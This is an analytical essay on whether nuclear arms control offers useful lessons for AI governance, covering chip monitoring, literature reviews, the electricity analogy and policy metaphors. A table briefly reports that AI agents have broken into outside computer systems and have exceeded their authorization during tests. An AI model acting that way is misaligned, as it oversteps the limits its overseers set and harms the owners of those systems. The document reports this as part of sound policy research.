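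The strongest objection to building monitoring hardware into chips is that it creates a new weakness. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a mechanism for examining what a chip computes would be at least a government-mandated security hole and at worst a way to watch everyone's computing. It might also drive some users to an underground market. Rival countries have the same worry about each other. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a "backdoor", after American legislators had proposed requiring chips to report their location. Nvidia denied it and publicly opposed kill switches. In December it said it was developing optional software that would let customers monitor their chips, including their location.

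China and the United States are each unlikely to trust inspection equipment that the other's companies designed alone. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem. Under START I, the host country supplied some of the inspectors' equipment and examined the rest, while the inspectors tested it against known standards to check for tampering. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to show that their methods for estimating its size worked. Sastry and colleagues suggest similar pilot studies for computing power. A trial at one data center in each country would cost little and would show whether inspectors can count chips without learning what their owners use them for.

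## How far AI resembles nuclear technology

The comparison between chips and uranium is part of a much broader one between AI and nuclear technology. Critics have long said that the two technologies differ too much for any of it to be useful. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, wrote her 2025 review partly to answer them.

### What the 43 works use the comparison for

Hatz found her 43 works by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language writing that mentioned AI together with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", and by checking reference lists. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or regulation. She excluded works that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations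 for AI.

These rules would exclude an essay that simply rejects the comparison. People who study nuclear history and find no lessons in it for AI may also see little reason to say so in print. The review is therefore better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of whether they should.

Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address:

- the early years of a powerful technology, mainly the 1940s;
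- international security, including races and deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements;
- safety regulation within one country.

Works on domestic regulation are fairly new, and many draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations instead of weapons. One proposal, "affirmative safety", would require AI developers to show that certain risks stay below a set limit, so a regulator would not have to prove a system was dangerous. Others borrow from nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator pay for an accident up to a limit, or from the rules for reporting accidents and near misses. Hatz calls these works quite optimistic, which is understandable. Companies run many power stations, sell to civilians and worry about accidents, so they resemble AI developers more than missile forces do. A government can also regulate its own companies without a rival's agreement.

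Her main conclusion is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can use concepts such as deterrence to describe how rivals behave, and they can learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan. The comparison also makes ambitious policies easier to discuss, because the American government once seriously considered handing its atomic monopoly to an international body.

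A warning from nuclear history applies to AI only if the political situations are alike, though the technologies need not be. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, matters only if China would see an American proposal much as the Soviet Union saw that one. Using nuclear history to widen the range of policies under consideration requires the least similarity, but it can also introduce bad ideas, such as the preventive war that some American generals wanted in the 1940s.

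Some researchers choose the nuclear comparison partly for convenience. Fujimoto and Benz say they rely on nuclear arms control because of the scale of the danger, because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence, and because using several comparisons would have fragmented their argument. Familiar concepts make a paper easier to follow, but they may not fit AI.

### The comparison with electricity

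The most common objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses across the economy. Allan Dafoe helped to develop this idea as well as the nuclear comparison. In *Engines of Power*, he and Jeffrey Ding found that electricity's effects on armed forces were broad and slow, and favored countries with a strong electrical industry. In a 2024 book, Ding argued that countries gain more economic power by spreading such a technology widely than by inventing it first. If AI works this way, nobody should expect a moment like July 1945, when one country suddenly had a weapon no other had.

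Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn apply the objection to nonproliferation in their 2025 article for AI Frontiers. They point out that chips are hard to control, and that one use of nuclear technology, the bomb, matters far more in world politics than the rest. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. They argue that a state with even one crude bomb is in a very different position from a state with none, while the value of AI depends on how well it performs. They would rather copy bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

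Their objection doesn't cover everything that AI governance took from the Cold War. Horowitz had suggested the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model for rules on autonomous weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also find the differences between the technologies more important than the similarities, yet they recommend the same agreement as a precedent. They add that the United States shared permissive action link technology, which locks a nuclear weapon until someone enters a code, with the Soviet Union, and suggest that Washington and Beijing similarly share safety technology for AI. These critics object more to controls on the spread of AI than to Cold War lessons about how rivals can behave.

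Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject more of the comparison in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean something like electricity, and they say that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI normal technology* (2025). They recommend resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, and think drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters worse. In a follow-up, also from the Institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they call nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint.

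*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. It still allows that the policies Narayanan and Kapoor propose may be right, which suggests that the choice of comparison determines less about policy than either side implies.

Much of this disagreement is about the future, so studying the 1940s more closely won't show who is right. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often have that future system in mind, while people who compare it with electricity are usually thinking of the systems on sale now.

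### The differences listed in 2021

Zaidi and Dafoe began their study of the Baruch Plan with the case for and against comparing AI to nuclear technology. They chose nuclear technology because policymakers took its power seriously as soon as the world learned of it, and because many people thought it could threaten human existence. It also involved complex, fast-moving science, and its early history had elements of an arms race. They thought the next best case might be the proposals made between 1920 and 1945 for international control of aviation.

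They then listed seven differences between the technologies and four between the historical settings. The table includes all seven technological differences and one of the historical ones.

| Difference from nuclear technology, as of 2021 | Events since | The difference now |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, not states, lead development | Private investment has grown, and the American government mostly relies on voluntary commitments | Larger |
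| Research is open and international | Leading companies publish less and restrict access to some models | Smaller for the most advanced systems |
| AI is already valuable and widely used, with lower barriers to entry | More people use AI, though training a leading model costs more | Larger, except for leading models |
| The danger is harder to see | AI agents have broken into outside computer systems, but nothing has happened on the scale of Hiroshima | Smaller |
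| Accidents are harder to manage | Agents have exceeded their authorization during tests | Larger |
| Developments are harder to verify | Researchers have designed checks, but the United States and China have not agreed to inspections | About the same |
| Strategic value has no obvious ceiling | No country has gained a decisive lead | Untested |
| Relations between the great powers are less hostile than in the 1940s | The United States has restricted chip exports to China, and both governments treat AI as a contest | Smaller |

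Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, illustrates the change in openness. Ferguson (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that Anthropic gave more than 50 large organizations access to the model instead of releasing it to everyone. But the company expected others to match it within six to 18 months, so secrecy would preserve its lead for much less than the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs. Ferguson also describes a June 2026 order by President Trump that asks some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. The review is voluntary, which would have made no sense for atomic bombs in 1946, since the government owned them.

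Zaidi and Dafoe thought AI accidents would be harder to manage than nuclear ones because AI, unlike bombs and power plants, is a complex adaptive system. If Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents is right, this difference is real for a single device but smaller for a whole organization.

Polls suggest that Americans have become worried about AI but don't see its danger as they see that of nuclear weapons. A 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI gave Americans' average ratings of the impact of 15 global risks. Weapons of mass destruction rated highest, at 3.04, while harmful consequences from AI rated second lowest, at 2.29, above only the failure to address climate change. By 2026, 76 percent of Americans in a poll that Ferguson cites thought AI needed regulation, though that poll asked a different question.

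People seem to worry about AI for reasons other than extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Advocates who use the nuclear comparison to win public support for strict controls may therefore be choosing one of their weaker arguments.

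### Who drew the line between peaceful and military use

Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear controls work because there are "hard lines between peaceful and military use". A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and they say those two processes have no peaceful purpose. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

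The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who wrote a history of the IAEA, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were arguments about where the thresholds lay. In her account, these thresholds came out of political, legal and technical negotiation, and states adopted the instruments they could agree on even if others would have been more reliable.

France and Japan have extracted plutonium to make reactor fuel, so the process does have a peaceful use. Iran and the United States argued for years about whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave Iran a right to enrich uranium. In 2015 they and five other powers agreed on a temporary limit on enrichment of 3.67 percent. That level is safer than 90 percent for physical reasons, but diplomats chose the exact figure through negotiation.

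Her argument is limited because both sides in the Iranian dispute could measure enrichment, whereas no equivalent test exists for a trained model. Governments could still negotiate a line for AI, but they would find it harder to tell whether anyone had crossed it.

Röhrlich also questions the common claim that Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people involved in early nuclear policy believed they could not prevent the spread, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create. Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal also served to draw attention away from military uses of nuclear technology and to establish American leadership. If she is right, the lack of an AI disaster is a weaker objection to the comparison than it seems, because even Hiroshima did not lead to quick agreement.

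*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that the IAEA divides work clearly between levels of government, with international inspectors verifying nuclear material and national regulators keeping control of plant safety. This division has little to do with uranium, so an AI agency could copy it. The paper is more critical of the IAEA's treatment of countries without nuclear weapons, which have little power to contest how it enforces the rules.

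### What comparisons do to policy

*AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 comparisons that people have made for AI. Each draws attention to different problems. Policymakers who see AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons are likely to focus on proliferation and races between states, and those who see it as the new electricity on industry and the distribution of income. Describing AI as a product suggests regulating it through product safety law, which Maas thinks may miss risks that arise during development.

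Maas argues that such comparisons can influence which inventions attract support, which scholars study them, what reaches the political agenda, which remedies policymakers consider and how courts apply existing law. In one of his examples, the US military treated the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, which supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Comparing AI to the bomb probably also influenced who studied AI governance, since it gave arms control specialists a reason to join the field.

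The experimental evidence is modest. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favored law enforcement more than people who read about it as a "virus". But a majority favored law enforcement in both groups, and when Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment with more controls in 2014, they found no effect of the metaphor. Two experiments tested descriptions of AI itself:

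- Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found more support for AI among people who read about it as social progress than among those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, had no effect by themselves.
- Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested 2,142 Americans. Those who read positive messages about AI's environmental impact supported regulation less and subsidies more.

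Neither experiment compared AI with nuclear weapons, and both tested the general public. Officials who work on AI every day know a lot about it, so one short text may affect them less. They also hear the same comparison for years, and survey experiments don't reproduce that repeated exposure.

### Evidence that a comparison helped or misled

Historians can study how comparisons influence officials by asking which one best explains the option they chose. According to an essay for the Rockefeller Foundation, President Johnson's advisers argued in 1965 about whether Vietnam was more like Munich or Korea. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong applied this method to that debate in a 1992 book. He found that both comparisons explained why Johnson intervened, but Korea also explained why he limited the war, because China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border. Researchers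 could study decisions on AI the same way once the records become public.

To show that the nuclear comparison misled a government, researchers would need evidence that officials relied on it, that they would otherwise have chosen differently, and that a difference between AI and nuclear technology explains the bad result. Showing that the comparison helped would require the same kind of evidence. A policy's resemblance to a Cold War precedent is not enough, because officials might have thought of a hotline, for example, without the comparison.

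*AI is (not) the new* (2026) warns that loose comparisons between whole technologies lead governments to apply old solutions to different problems, and recommends comparing specific mechanisms instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarizes a study by RAND's Vermeer that compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer found that none fitted perfectly and that the most useful lessons would depend on which risks materialized.

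Ferguson compares 2026 with the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, though he concedes that the comparison is imperfect. He suggests that China might act first by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates production of the most advanced chips. His own precedent does not support that forecast, because the Soviet Union, the weaker side during the American monopoly, responded by building a bomb, not by launching a preventive attack.

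Researchers have been making predictions about AI with specific dates since the field began. Someone could group these predictions by the analogy each researcher relied on and compare how accurate each group was.
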